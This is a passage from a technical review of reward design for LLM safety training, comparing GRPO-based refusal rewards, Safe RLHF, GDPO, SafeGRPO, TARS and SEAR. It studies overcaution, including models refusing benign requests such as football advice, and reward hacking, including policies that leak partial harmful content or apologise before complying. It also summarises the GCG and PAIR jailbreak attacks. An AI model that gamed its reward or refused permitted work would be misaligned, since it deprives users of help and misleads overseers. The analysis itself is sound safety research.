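| By prompt type, label "benign" | $h$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
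| Constraint | $h$, if $s \ge 0.9$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | excluded |

A reward based on safety alone scores both refusals only 0.05 above the safe full answer, but GRPO can turn that small margin into a large difference in advantage. While the group still contains the harmful answer, the safe full answer has an advantage of +0.49, close to the refusals' +0.62. Once the policy has stopped writing the harmful answer, the refusals each have an advantage of +0.71 and the safe full answer has −1.41, so training pushes hard against the answer the shop owner should get. A policy can also exploit this reward by writing harmless text with no useful content.

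The sum, the product and the minimum all rank the safe full answer highest. They also tie the blanket refusal with the harmful answer, at 1.1 for the sum and 0.1 for the other two. Any formula that treats the two scores alike produces this tie, because (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are the same pair in a different order. A group that contains only those two kinds of answer therefore gives no training signal.

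Unequal weights break the tie between the blanket refusal and the harmful answer. With a reward of $ws+(1-w)h$, the refusal scores higher than the harmful answer when $w$ is above 0.5, and the safe full answer scores highest for any $w$ between about 0.11 and 0.89. This range assumes that a safe full answer exists. A plainly harmful prompt has none, so the best the policy can do is refuse and offer alternatives. If it instead leaks part of the harmful information and scores 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, the leak beats the refusal with alternatives by 1.6 to 1.5 under the equal sum, 0.63 to 0.5 under the product and 0.7 to 0.5 under the minimum. A weighted sum ranks the refusal with alternatives above the leak only if $w$ is above 0.57.

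The policy can therefore exploit all three formulas with partial leaks, but each formula also has its own weakness. Under a sum, the policy can raise whichever score is easier to raise and let the other fall. The product prevents this, since a safety score near zero keeps the reward near zero however helpful the answer is. But if the judge gives refusals zero for helpfulness, a perfect refusal and a completely unsafe answer both get zero reward. Under the minimum, only the lower score counts, so training does not push an answer's safety score above its helpfulness score.

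Many developers avoid merging the scores on most prompts by using a different reward for each prompt type. TARS, for example, scores safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on the rest. The ranking of answers to a borderline prompt then depends on the prompt's label. The refusals rank first if it is labeled harmful, but the harmful full answer ranks first if it is labeled benign, because the helpfulness reward doesn't measure safety. Beacon's minimum rule addresses this by capping the reward on benign prompts at the safety score.

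*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train models that can look up written safety rules before answering. On a harmful prompt, a safe answer scores 1.5 and an unsafe one 0. On a benign but sensitive prompt, safety adds 0.5 and compliance adds 1.0. A refusal therefore scores 0.5, a safe full answer 1.5 and a harmful full answer 1.0. Each faulty look-up subtracts 0.4. The total is then multiplied by checks for correct format and for invented rules, so an answer scores 0 if it cites a rule the model never looked up.

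After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen3-8B model gave safe answers to 97.20% of harmful prompts, averaged over five benchmarks, and over-refused 14.98% of benign ones. Reinforcement learning raised the safe-answer rate to 98.98% and cut over-refusal to 4.33%. The original model over-refused 5.07% of benign prompts, and the final model's averages are better than the original's on both measures. However, the whole improvement in over-refusal over the original model comes from the hard prompts of OR-Bench, where the rate fell from 15.09% to 5.23%, and OR-Bench also supplied the benign training prompts. The rate rose on the other four over-refusal benchmarks, including from 3.20% to 5.60% on XSTest. Classifiers from the same family, Qwen3Guard, provided the training rewards and scored the tests.

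A constraint deliberately treats the two scores unequally by selecting the most helpful answer among those with a safety score of at least 0.9. In the example, this excludes only the harmful answer and selects the safe full answer. It would also exclude the partial leak. Answers at 0.90 and 1.00 satisfy the constraint equally, which is its main weakness. Training therefore favours adding detail until the judge's score is just above 0.9, and it favours harmful answers that the judge mistakenly scores at 0.9 or higher.

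### Safe RLHF: a weight that adjusts itself

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning, which they believed no one had done before. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Separating the questions raised agreement between crowdworkers to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

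The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness data. The cost model learns from the safe and unsafe marks as well as from the rankings, so that a cost above zero means harmful and a cost below zero means safe. Ideally every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average instead:

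$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $d$ sets how strict the constraint is. To solve the problem, they turned the constraint into a penalty with a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$. Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. While the average cost is too high, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. When the policy meets the constraint, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

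At any moment, then, the policy trains on a weighted sum, which in the shop owner example is $h + \lambda s$, leaving out a constant. With $\lambda = 0$, the harmful answer scores highest. The safe full answer overtakes the harmful one when $\lambda$ passes 0.12, and the blanket refusal overtakes the harmful one when $\lambda$ passes 1. Above 8, the refusal with alternatives beats the safe full answer, and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier is useful if it settles between these extremes without a search for the right value.

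Constraining average safety allows some harmful answers that the per-answer threshold would rule out. A policy that always gives the safe full answer has an average safety of 0.95. If it gives the harmful answer one time in seventeen, average safety falls to 0.9, which still satisfies the constraint, and average helpfulness rises from 0.900 to 0.906, so the optimal policy includes some harmful answers. The harm allowed also depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts are cooking questions with perfectly safe answers, average safety on the other half can be as low as 0.8.

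Dai and colleagues used PPO to apply the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the model's answers to the test prompts harmful before this training and 2.45% after it. The drop can't be credited to the constraint alone, because from the second round on the researchers also added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model. To test the multiplier more directly, they also trained with fixed weights, using $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluation. The researchers did not report a separate rate of over-refusal on benign prompts.

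*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two alternatives to constraining the average cost. HC-RLHF requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and RAD compares whole distributions of cost.

### Summing before or after normalisation

Switching from PPO to GRPO complicates summing rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a group of two answers, each of which can earn 0 or 1 on each of two criteria. If the totals are 0 and 2, the better answer meets both criteria and should get a larger advantage than if the totals were 0 and 1. But the standard deviation is also twice as large, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. (The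 paper uses the sample standard deviation; the formula given earlier yields −1 and +1 in both cases.) Summing can also erase the difference between answers entirely, as in the tie between the blanket refusal and the harmful answer.

GDPO, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)} + \frac{h_i - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{std}(h)}$$

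The group with totals 0 and 2 now gets advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, twice those of the group with totals 0 and 1. Normalising again over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On tool use, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GDPO instead of GRPO raised its accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.33% to 80.66%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates reward totals of 1 and 2, but in this experiment the model trained that way never learned the format.

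The shop owner example gives some reason to doubt that GDPO would help with refusals. With all four answers in the group, GDPO gives the harmful answer −0.68 and the blanket refusal −0.85, so it breaks the tie in favour of the harmful answer. Without the harmful answer, the safety scores differ by only 0.05, but dividing by their small standard deviation gives this difference as much weight as the whole range of helpfulness scores. The refusal with alternatives then gets +0.71 and the safe full answer −0.19. Ordinary GRPO on the sum gives them +0.05 and +1.20, which is the right order. Separate normalisation is safer when the scores are 0 or 1, since equal safety scores then contribute nothing. Chen and colleagues also found no benefit from GDPO in their comparison.

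Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to maximise the easy one regardless of the weights. This finding may matter more for refusal training. In their mathematics runs, the easy reward was for short answers, and cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7B model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more answers exceeded the limit.

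In refusal training, safety is usually the easy reward, so copying the recipe would mean rewarding safety only when the answer is also helpful. That makes sense on benign prompts, but on harmful prompts it would remove the reward for refusing. The opposite rule rewards helpfulness only when safety is at least 0.9. Adding this reward to the safety score gives the four answers totals of 1.1, 1.5, 1.85 and 0.1, which puts the tied answers in the right order. Because the rule checks each answer separately, even an occasional harmful answer gets no reward for helpfulness.

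### A safety budget inside GRPO

Normalisation is a particular problem for constrained training, which relies on changing a weight and having the policy respond. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if rewards and costs are summed first, the weight that actually reaches the policy is

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

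where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of component $k$ within the group and $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is that of the weighted sum. In the shop owner example with equal weights of 1, the effective weight of safety is 1.22 while the harmful answer is in the group and 0.08 once it is gone. Changing one multiplier also changes $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$, and with it the effective weight of everything else. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each component before applying the multipliers, much as GDPO does. They tested this on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, but not on refusals.

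Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied the idea to refusals with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text. Han replaced the single constraint on average cost with two budgets, allowing at most 10% harmful answers on harmful prompts and at most 10% refusals on benign ones. Each budget has its own multiplier. The underlying reward on a harmful prompt is $1 - p_h$, where $p_h$ is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the answer gives harmful help. On a benign prompt it is $0.65\,p_f + 0.35\,(1-p_r)$, where $p_f$ is the estimated probability that the answer is useful and $p_r$ is the estimated probability that it is a refusal.

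With the penalty added, the reward on a harmful prompt becomes $1-(1+\lambda)p_h$. Ordinary GRPO cancels the multiplier. Suppose two answers have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.2 with $\lambda = 0$, and 0 and −3 with $\lambda = 4$, but their advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. In Han's runs, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the policy any safer.

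A biased scorer can also make the budget impossible to meet. GRPO works if the scorer ranks answers correctly, but the multiplier depends on comparing the scorer's average with the budget, so the average must also be accurate. Han's scorer, a 4-billion-parameter open model, put the refusal rate on benign prompts at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. If a scorer overstates a rate by $b$, the multiplier can only settle where the true rate equals the budget minus $b$. With a 10% budget and a 16-point overstatement, the true rate would have to be −6%, so the multiplier for refusals kept rising and pushed the policy away from refusing. Han corrected the scores used in the penalties and budgets by fitting them to labelled training answers, but kept the raw scores in the underlying reward because the correction gives some different answers the same score, which would make the ranking less precise.

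| How Han computed advantages | Safety budget | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | none | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | corrected scores | 10.2 | not reported |
| Each component normalised first | raw scores | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Each component normalised first | corrected scores | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| No division by standard deviation | none | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| No division by standard deviation | corrected scores | 6.1 | 4.0 |

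The figures are averages over three training runs, with harm measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts and over-refusal on 100 benign ones. With both repairs, harmful answers fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, with a drop in every run. On HADES, an image benchmark not used in training, they fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. Over-refusal tripled, but that is only about three more refusals per 100 prompts. Han's abstract gives an over-refusal rate of at most 2% because it pools these prompts with 300 easier ones. Training did more than make the model more cautious. When Han merely instructed the original model to decline harmful requests, it gave harmful answers 5.0% of the time but refused 25% of the benign prompts.

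Han's experiments also help to explain Dai and colleagues' result with fixed weights. Using a different scorer, Han fixed the weight for harm at 2, roughly the highest value the multiplier had reached in a constrained run. This gave 8.1% harmful answers, statistically indistinguishable from the constrained run's 7.6%. Fixing the weight at 1.42, the multiplier's final value, gave 12.0%, no better than training without a budget. A good fixed weight can therefore match the multiplier, but the multiplier's final value isn't a reliable guide to what that weight should be. With the open scorer, a fixed weight of 2 did worse than the corrected budget, at 9.7% against 7.1% in single runs. The main practical benefit of a budget is probably avoiding the search for a good weight, though it requires labelling a few hundred answers. These experiments trained a 2-billion-parameter model for 80 steps, so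 they are weak evidence for how a budget would work on a large model.

### Four learned scores, added together

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* tests the simplest option, equal weighting. The researchers trained a small classifier on 7,000 examples to score answers for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and used the average of the four scores as the GRPO reward. They sampled four answers per prompt from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and used no KL penalty.

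On 1,000 held-out prompts, the same classifier's average safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for the 0.5B model, from 0.62 to 0.82 for the 7B model and from 0.67 to 0.85 for the 14B model. The other scores rose less. Three annotators compared the 7B model's answers before and after training on 100 prompts. They preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

Safety has only a quarter of the weight in this reward. If the other three scores all favored full answers, as helpfulness does, a harmful full answer would easily outscore a blanket refusal. Evidently they don't all do this, because actionability rose together with safety on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The annotators who rated the training examples probably gave refusals some credit for suggesting alternatives, which would make the total reward less likely to favor harmful answers than the formula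 suggests.

The paper also reports a 0.5B model trained with a reward model that predicted the total score directly. Its safety score was slightly higher, at 0.72, but its meaningfulness score was 0.02 lower and it refused somewhat more than necessary. The researchers credit the four separate scores with keeping the balance. But both reward models estimate the same total, so the difference must come from how accurately each predicts it, or from chance in a single run.

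The evidence has larger gaps. The abstract mentions a comparison with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. But according to the text, the researchers lacked the resources for a full comparison, and they only speculate about how PPO would have done. All 7,000 prompts were adversarial, so the researchers did not directly test their claim that the models did not become too quick to refuse valid requests. For the smallest model, the combined scores of 0.54 and 0.66 don't match the averages of their four components, 0.51 and 0.65.

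### Rules instead of a learned score

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, did without a learned reward model and scored answers by fixed rules. Their models take an image and a text, which can be harmless separately but harmful together. The policy must describe the image, label the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe, and then either refuse or answer. The reward is

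$$R = F \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}})$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. If the label for the combination is wrong, both parts are zero. If it is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is correct, and $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the policy refused an unsafe request or answered a safe one. A policy that labels everything correctly but then does the wrong thing gets 0.5.

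The rules detect refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe", and they don't check what else the answer contains. If the shop owner's question has the reference label "safe" and the policy's labels are all correct, the two refusals get 0.5 and both full answers get 1, including the harmful one. On an unsafe prompt, a policy could get the full reward by apologising and then giving the instructions. A good answer to the shop owner could also count as a refusal if it contains the word "cannot".

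Few prompts like the shop owner's would have made it into training. To build their dataset of 3,000 image and text pairs, Rong and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the safety of each image, each text and each combination from 0 to 10. They kept a pair only if each rating was either at most 3 or at least 7, and was given with high confidence. This filter makes the labels more reliable, which matters a great deal when a wrong label reverses the reward, but it also removes many cases where the right answer is unclear.

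Rong and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL reasoning models with eight rollouts per prompt. For the 8B model, the average safety rating on three jailbreak benchmarks rose from 89.28 to 99.02 out of 100, and the rating on SIUO, where the image and the text are each harmless alone, rose from 86.52 to 94.31. These are average ratings from GPT-4o-mini, not attack success rates. VLGuard, one of the three jailbreak benchmarks, also supplied training data. Average performance on five general benchmarks rose slightly, from 77.98% to 78.75%. Models trained with only one of the two parts of the reward were less safe. The study did not compare the rules with a learned reward under the same GRPO setup.

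The methods differed most in over-refusal. On MOSSBench, a set of 300 benign requests that look risky, supervised fine-tuning on the VLGuard data raised the 8B model's refusal rate from 21% to 95%, and fine-tuning on examples of safety reasoning raised it to 64%. SafeGRPO lowered it to 20%, three fewer refusals than the original model. Its reward penalises refusing safe requests, but the model probably already answered most of the safe requests left in the training set after the filtering.

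## Experiments that change one part of the training recipe

We can calculate which answer a reward ranks first, but what a model learns also depends on its earlier training and the prompts it sees. Kim and colleagues varied these parts separately in experiments with TARS, which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering it. SEAR, a June 2026 follow-up also from Carnegie Mellon, keeps the general approach but scores the reasoning and the answer separately.

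### The TARS prompts and reward

The 1,000 harmful prompts for the light fine-tuning stage came from the safety datasets WildJailbreak (400), Aegis (300) and SafeEdit (300). The researchers removed any DeepSeek-R1 examples with empty reasoning.

For the reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues built a pool of 2,000 other harmful prompts. They took 1,200 from WildJailbreak and Aegis and generated 800 by attacking their own fine-tuned model. Their attack method, rainbow teaming, searches for a working prompt for every combination of ten risks (such as fraud) and twelve styles (such as slang or role play), so one run of the attack yields 120 prompts. These prompts suit GRPO because the model probably doesn't already refuse them every time. Half of the non-harmful prompts were ordinary requests from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the other half were borderline prompts from the easier part of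 OR-Bench. Each training run used 2,000 prompts in total, so a harmful share of 0.3 meant 600 harmful, 700 ordinary and 700 borderline prompts.

GRPO then samples eight rollouts per prompt, and each gets the reward

$$R = F \times \begin{cases} S & \text{on a harmful prompt} \\ H & \text{on a benign or borderline prompt} \end{cases}$$

$F$ is 1 if the output contains the markers that open and close the reasoning, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. $S$ comes from a moderation classifier that gives the answer a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 in each of several categories, such as harassment and violence. If $m$ is the highest of these scores,

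$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1-m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer whose worst category scores 0.05 therefore gets the full reward, and one whose worst category scores 0.30 gets 0.70. The researchers left this margin to give the policy more freedom to explore. $H$ is the score from GRM, a general preference model, after a sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

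Both judges evaluate only the final answer, and the format check does not evaluate the text between the markers. The quality of the reasoning therefore influences the reward only through the answer.

To measure safety, Kim and colleagues ran four automated attacks on the 400 text behaviours of HarmBench and averaged the share of attacks the model resisted. One of the attacks, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes a harmful reply more likely when added to the prompt. In another, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target model's answers. They measured over-refusal with the safe prompts in XSTest.

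### Harmful prompts alone

When the researchers trained on harmful prompts only, the reward rose to 0.9993 and the average output shrank to about 348 tokens, far below the limit of 4,096. They contrast this with mathematics, where better performance tends to come with longer outputs.

At a reward of 0.9993, GRPO has almost nothing left to learn from. Any answer that the classifier penalises loses at least 0.1, so at most seven answers in a thousand were penalised, and at most about one group in eighteen contained such an answer. In all the other groups the advantages were zero, so the reward no longer corrected any habits the policy had picked up earlier in training.

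The policy's habits were brief reasoning and refusal. Kim and colleagues found that the policy settled on the shortest kind of reasoning it had seen during fine-tuning. If some fine-tuning examples had empty reasoning, the policy learned to omit reasoning altogether, and it could still pass the format check because both markers were present.

The researchers asked the resulting model how to shoot a goal in football. It reasoned that instructions might help somebody injure another player, and offered to talk about the rules instead. The version with empty reasoning apologised and refused. A model trained on a mix in which half the prompts were harmful gave a long answer. Some of its advice is poor, such as aiming for the top of the crossbar, but the answer would still count as a success on a test of over-refusal.

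The researchers call this reward hacking, though it doesn't require a classifier error. The classifier correctly scored refusals of harmful prompts as safe. The problem arose because the training set contained no prompts for which refusing lowered the reward.

### Adding benign and borderline prompts

To discourage refusals, Kim and colleagues added benign and borderline prompts to the training mix and rewarded helpful responses to them. They tested five mixes of 2,000 prompts, with the harmful share ranging from 0.1 (200 prompts) to 0.9 (1,800 prompts). With a larger harmful share, the model resisted more attacks, but it also refused more of the safe prompts and reasoned more briefly.

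Because the total number of prompts was fixed, every added harmful prompt replaced a benign or borderline one. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether a model became more cautious because it was trained on more harmful prompts or because it was trained on fewer of the others. This matters for anyone who wants to add harmful prompts to an existing set, though hardly for a developer with a fixed training budget.

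The researchers argue that reasoning learned on benign prompts carries over to harmful ones. They point out that outputs during training were longer when the mix contained more benign prompts. Part of that difference may come from the mix itself, since helpful answers are usually longer than refusals. Their results on Sorry-Bench, a set of requests sorted by topic, are better evidence. The model trained with a share of 0.5 wrote an average of 290 tokens of reasoning for requests for hate speech, which are plainly harmful, and 457 for requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional, where the right answer is less obvious.

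The low refusal rates came mainly from the light fine-tuning stage, not from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning reduced refusals considerably compared with the original Qwen model and made the model slightly safer. Reinforcement learning at a share of 0.5 then increased safety further but reversed some of the gain in helpfulness.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of borderline prompts by training with and without them. With borderline prompts in the mix, the models at shares of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 refused less at about the same level of safety. This is a stronger result than the sweep because it improves the whole trade-off curve instead of choosing a different point on it. It also took few borderline prompts, only 100 of the 2,000 training prompts at a share of 0.9. However, OR-Bench, which supplied these prompts, and XSTest, which measured the effect, both consist of safe requests that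 look harmful. The researchers note that the two sets differ in distribution, but training on one could still help more with the other than with the borderline requests that real users send.

### A preference score on harmful prompts

Another way to discourage empty refusals is to change the reward on the harmful prompts. A general preference model such as GRM might score a refusal with an explanation above a bare apology, whereas the moderation classifier gives both the maximum score. The researchers therefore also trained models with GRM as the reward on these prompts.

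These models fell close to the same trade-off curve as the models with separate rewards. Using GRM for all prompts, half of them benign, gave a shifted curve that the researchers judged equivalent. With the moderation score on harmful prompts, changing the prompt mix could produce models across a wider span of the curve than with GRM, including very safe models that refuse more.

Kim and colleagues recommend separate rewards on this basis, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that separate rewards give a developer more control over the balance between resisting attacks and over-refusing. At the same rate of over-refusal, neither approach clearly produced a model that resisted more attacks. A single preference reward has the practical advantage that nobody has to label each prompt as harmful or benign first, so a wrong label can't reverse the ranking of the answers.

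### How much fine-tuning should come first

The initial fine-tuning also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. The researchers compared three versions of it, sampling eight answers to the benign and borderline training prompts for each version and recording the average and best reward. The last column shows the difference between the two.

| Learning rate | Passes over the data | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Best minus average |
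|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 | 0.8931 | 0.9470 | 0.0539 |
| 0.00003 (TARS) | 3 | 0.9118 | 0.9496 | 0.0378 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 0.8486 | 0.9122 | 0.0636 |

After reinforcement learning, the models that started from the middle amount of fine-tuning had the best and widest trade-off curve. The heaviest fine-tuning caused overfitting, and the models trained from it covered a narrower range and refused more. They still did somewhat better than the models that started from the lightest fine-tuning.

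Kim and colleagues attribute the result to diversity, arguing that a lightly trained model varies its answers more and so gives GRPO more to choose from. They cite the highest best-of-eight score as evidence, but the table supports this explanation less than they suggest. GRPO learns from differences within a group, and the gap between the best and average answers is smallest for the setting that worked best and largest for the heavily trained model. This may be partly because scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ, but a simpler explanation is that the middle setting produced a better starting model. The researchers measured only benign and borderline prompts, so their results don't show how often groups for harmful prompts contained both safe and unsafe answers, which matters most for learning to refuse.

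### TARS against imitation, preference pairs and reinforcement learning without reasoning

To find out whether the gains came from reinforcement learning or from reasoning, the researchers trained three alternatives on the same prompts, with about the same computation and the same five mixes:

- more supervised fine-tuning, on eight DeepSeek-R1 answers per prompt;
- a variant of DPO, in which the TARS reward ranks eight answers and the model learns from four pairs of better and worse ones;
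- reinforcement learning with the same rewards, but without written reasoning in either stage.

TARS had the best trade-off curve of the four. Reinforcement learning without reasoning outperformed supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, which suggests that the training method contributed more than the reasoning did. Adding harmful prompts to the training mix made models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO barely any safer. With reinforcement learning, changing the mix could adjust how safe the model became.

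The SFT comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because a better-tuned baseline might have closed some of the gap. The baseline used a learning rate of 0.0003, three times the rate that had overfitted in the test of initial fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues tried to strengthen it by keeping the eight of 16 answers with the highest TARS reward, and separately by training for longer on other harmful prompts. Neither helped, and they found that SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the examples or the amount of computation. But these extra runs used only rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, not the 0.00003 that had worked well in the first stage.

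The ranking also changed with the attack. Under PAIR, reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning, but under GCG the order was reversed. Part of the reason lies in how the researchers applied GCG to models that reason. Steering the final answer through a long stretch of reasoning would have taken too much computation, so they had GCG make the model begin complying at the point where its reasoning should start. This often disrupted the format, as the figures for the models trained with a harmful share of 0.5 show:

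| Attack | Method | Outputs that closed the reasoning (%) | Attacks resisted among those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | TARS | 68.65 | 92.79 |
| GCG | SFT | 91.85 | 82.73 |
| PAIR | TARS | 99.89 | 94.45 |
| PAIR | SFT | 94.79 | 72.97 |

When the reasoning never closed, TARS still resisted 83.82% of attacks and SFT 78.90%. For GCG, the weighted average across responses with closed and unclosed reasoning is roughly 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT, so TARS kept its lead despite the broken format.

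In some of these successes, the researchers report, a harmful answer appears where the reasoning should be, followed by the closing marker and a refusal. They judged only the text after the marker, so these outputs count as safe. They see this pattern as a sign that the model can recover after an attack has taken over its reasoning. That is fair if the user never sees the reasoning, but anyone can read an open model's reasoning.

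Kim and colleagues also compared TARS with larger models. TARS had a better trade-off than Llama 3.1 8B and models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. The released circuit-breaker models had been trained on XSTest, so the researchers retrained them without it to make the comparison fair. The retrained Mistral model produced gibberish in response to harmful prompts and many safe ones. The retrained Llama model came much closer to TARS, and the project page, Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS*, describes it as comparable with slightly lower performance.

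An analysis of the models' internal representations is weaker evidence. The researchers used UMAP to project the representations of GCG prompts and safe XSTest prompts onto a plane, then measured how widely a line could separate the two groups. The margin was 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. The researchers suggest that TARS teaches the model to tell harmful prompts from borderline ones before it starts reasoning. But UMAP does not preserve distances, so margins from four separate projections are hard to compare. GCG prompts also contain strings of odd characters, which would make them easy to tell apart from ordinary questions whatever their intent.

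The attacks were modest too. For PAIR, the researchers used an open seven-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed as both attacker and judge. They acknowledge that a stronger version of GCG could do more damage, though they expect it to hurt the other methods as well. The TARS models and their SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning counterparts all have 1.5 billion parameters, and each point on the curves appears to come from one training run. The ablations are therefore more convincing where a change moves several points in the same direction, as with the borderline prompts, than where the conclusion depends on two curves that are close together.

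### SEAR: scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

TARS does not score the content of the reasoning. SEAR argues that, as a result, safety-trained models often reason only to confirm a response they have already settled on. If a model decides from the wording of a borderline prompt that it will refuse, a few hundred tokens of cautious reasoning won't change the outcome. SEAR aims for the model to consider what a harmful response would involve before deciding, on the theory that this would help it tell harmful requests from ones that only look harmful.

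SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning) therefore uses two competing rewards on harmful prompts. The reasoning is rewarded more if it explores the harmful direction, and the answer is rewarded more if it is safe. On benign and borderline prompts, the whole output gets a single reward for helpfulness and for not refusing. That reward is the average of a preference model's score and the result of a language model's check for refusals.

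The researchers first gave each output a single score covering both aims, which caused two problems. The model learned to give safe answers more easily than it learned exploratory reasoning. Once nearly all the answers were safe, the remaining differences in reward came from the reasoning, and training kept making the reasoning more harmful. Over-refusal also got worse on benign prompts. The researchers believe the imbalance spilled over to these prompts because the same KL constraint applied to all prompts.

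The researchers then excluded rollouts whose answers already had the maximum safety score, so that the two aims would progress at a similar pace. With this change, the reasoning became less harmful during training, the opposite of what they had intended. Safe answers usually follow safe reasoning in the original models, so a reward that mainly reflected the answer's safety also reinforced the cautious reasoning before it.

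An example with invented scores shows why a single score has this effect. Suppose one rollout gets 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.2 for its answer, and another gets 0 and 1. Adding the scores gives totals of 0.5 and 1.0. GRPO then gives every token of the first rollout an advantage of −1 and every token of the second +1, so it discourages the exploratory reasoning along with the unsafe answer. If GRPO instead normalises the two scores separately and applies each to its own part of the output, the first rollout gets +1 for its reasoning and −1 for its answer, and the second gets the reverse.

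SEAR and GDPO both normalise rewards separately, but GDPO then adds the results and gives every token the same total, which SEAR does not. SEAR also skips any rollout whose answer has an advantage of zero. If all eight answers to a prompt are equally safe, the model learns nothing from that prompt, even from the reward for exploratory reasoning. With these changes, the reasoning on harmful prompts became more harmful only up to a point, and the answers remained safe.

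### What separate scores gained

The researchers tested safety with GCG and PAIR on HarmBench. They tested compliance on three sets of safe prompts that look harmful. One was XSTest, and another was the benign part of Fortress, whose prompts concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. For the third set, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, had collected 16,000 seemingly toxic queries across 44 safety-related categories. If $D$ is the share of attacks resisted and $C$ the share of safe prompts answered, the combined score is the quadratic mean

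$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + C^2}{2}}$$

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Both rewards, one score for the whole output, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 |
| Reward for the answer only, 1.5B | 0.892 |

If a model made both kinds of error equally often, raising its score from 0.892 to 0.930 would cut its error rate from 10.8% to 7.0%, which is a worthwhile improvement. But the quadratic mean is a lenient way to combine the two rates. A model that refused everything would score 0.707, slightly more than one that resisted 70% of attacks and answered 70% of safe prompts, so the score is informative only for models that do reasonably well on both.

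The three 1.5B models shared the same starting model, training prompts and reward models, so comparing them is a fair test of how the reward was applied. About half of the gain over the answer-only reward came from also rewarding the reasoning within a single score, and the rest came from scoring the reasoning and the answer separately. The single-score result is a little surprising because that version had behaved so badly in training.

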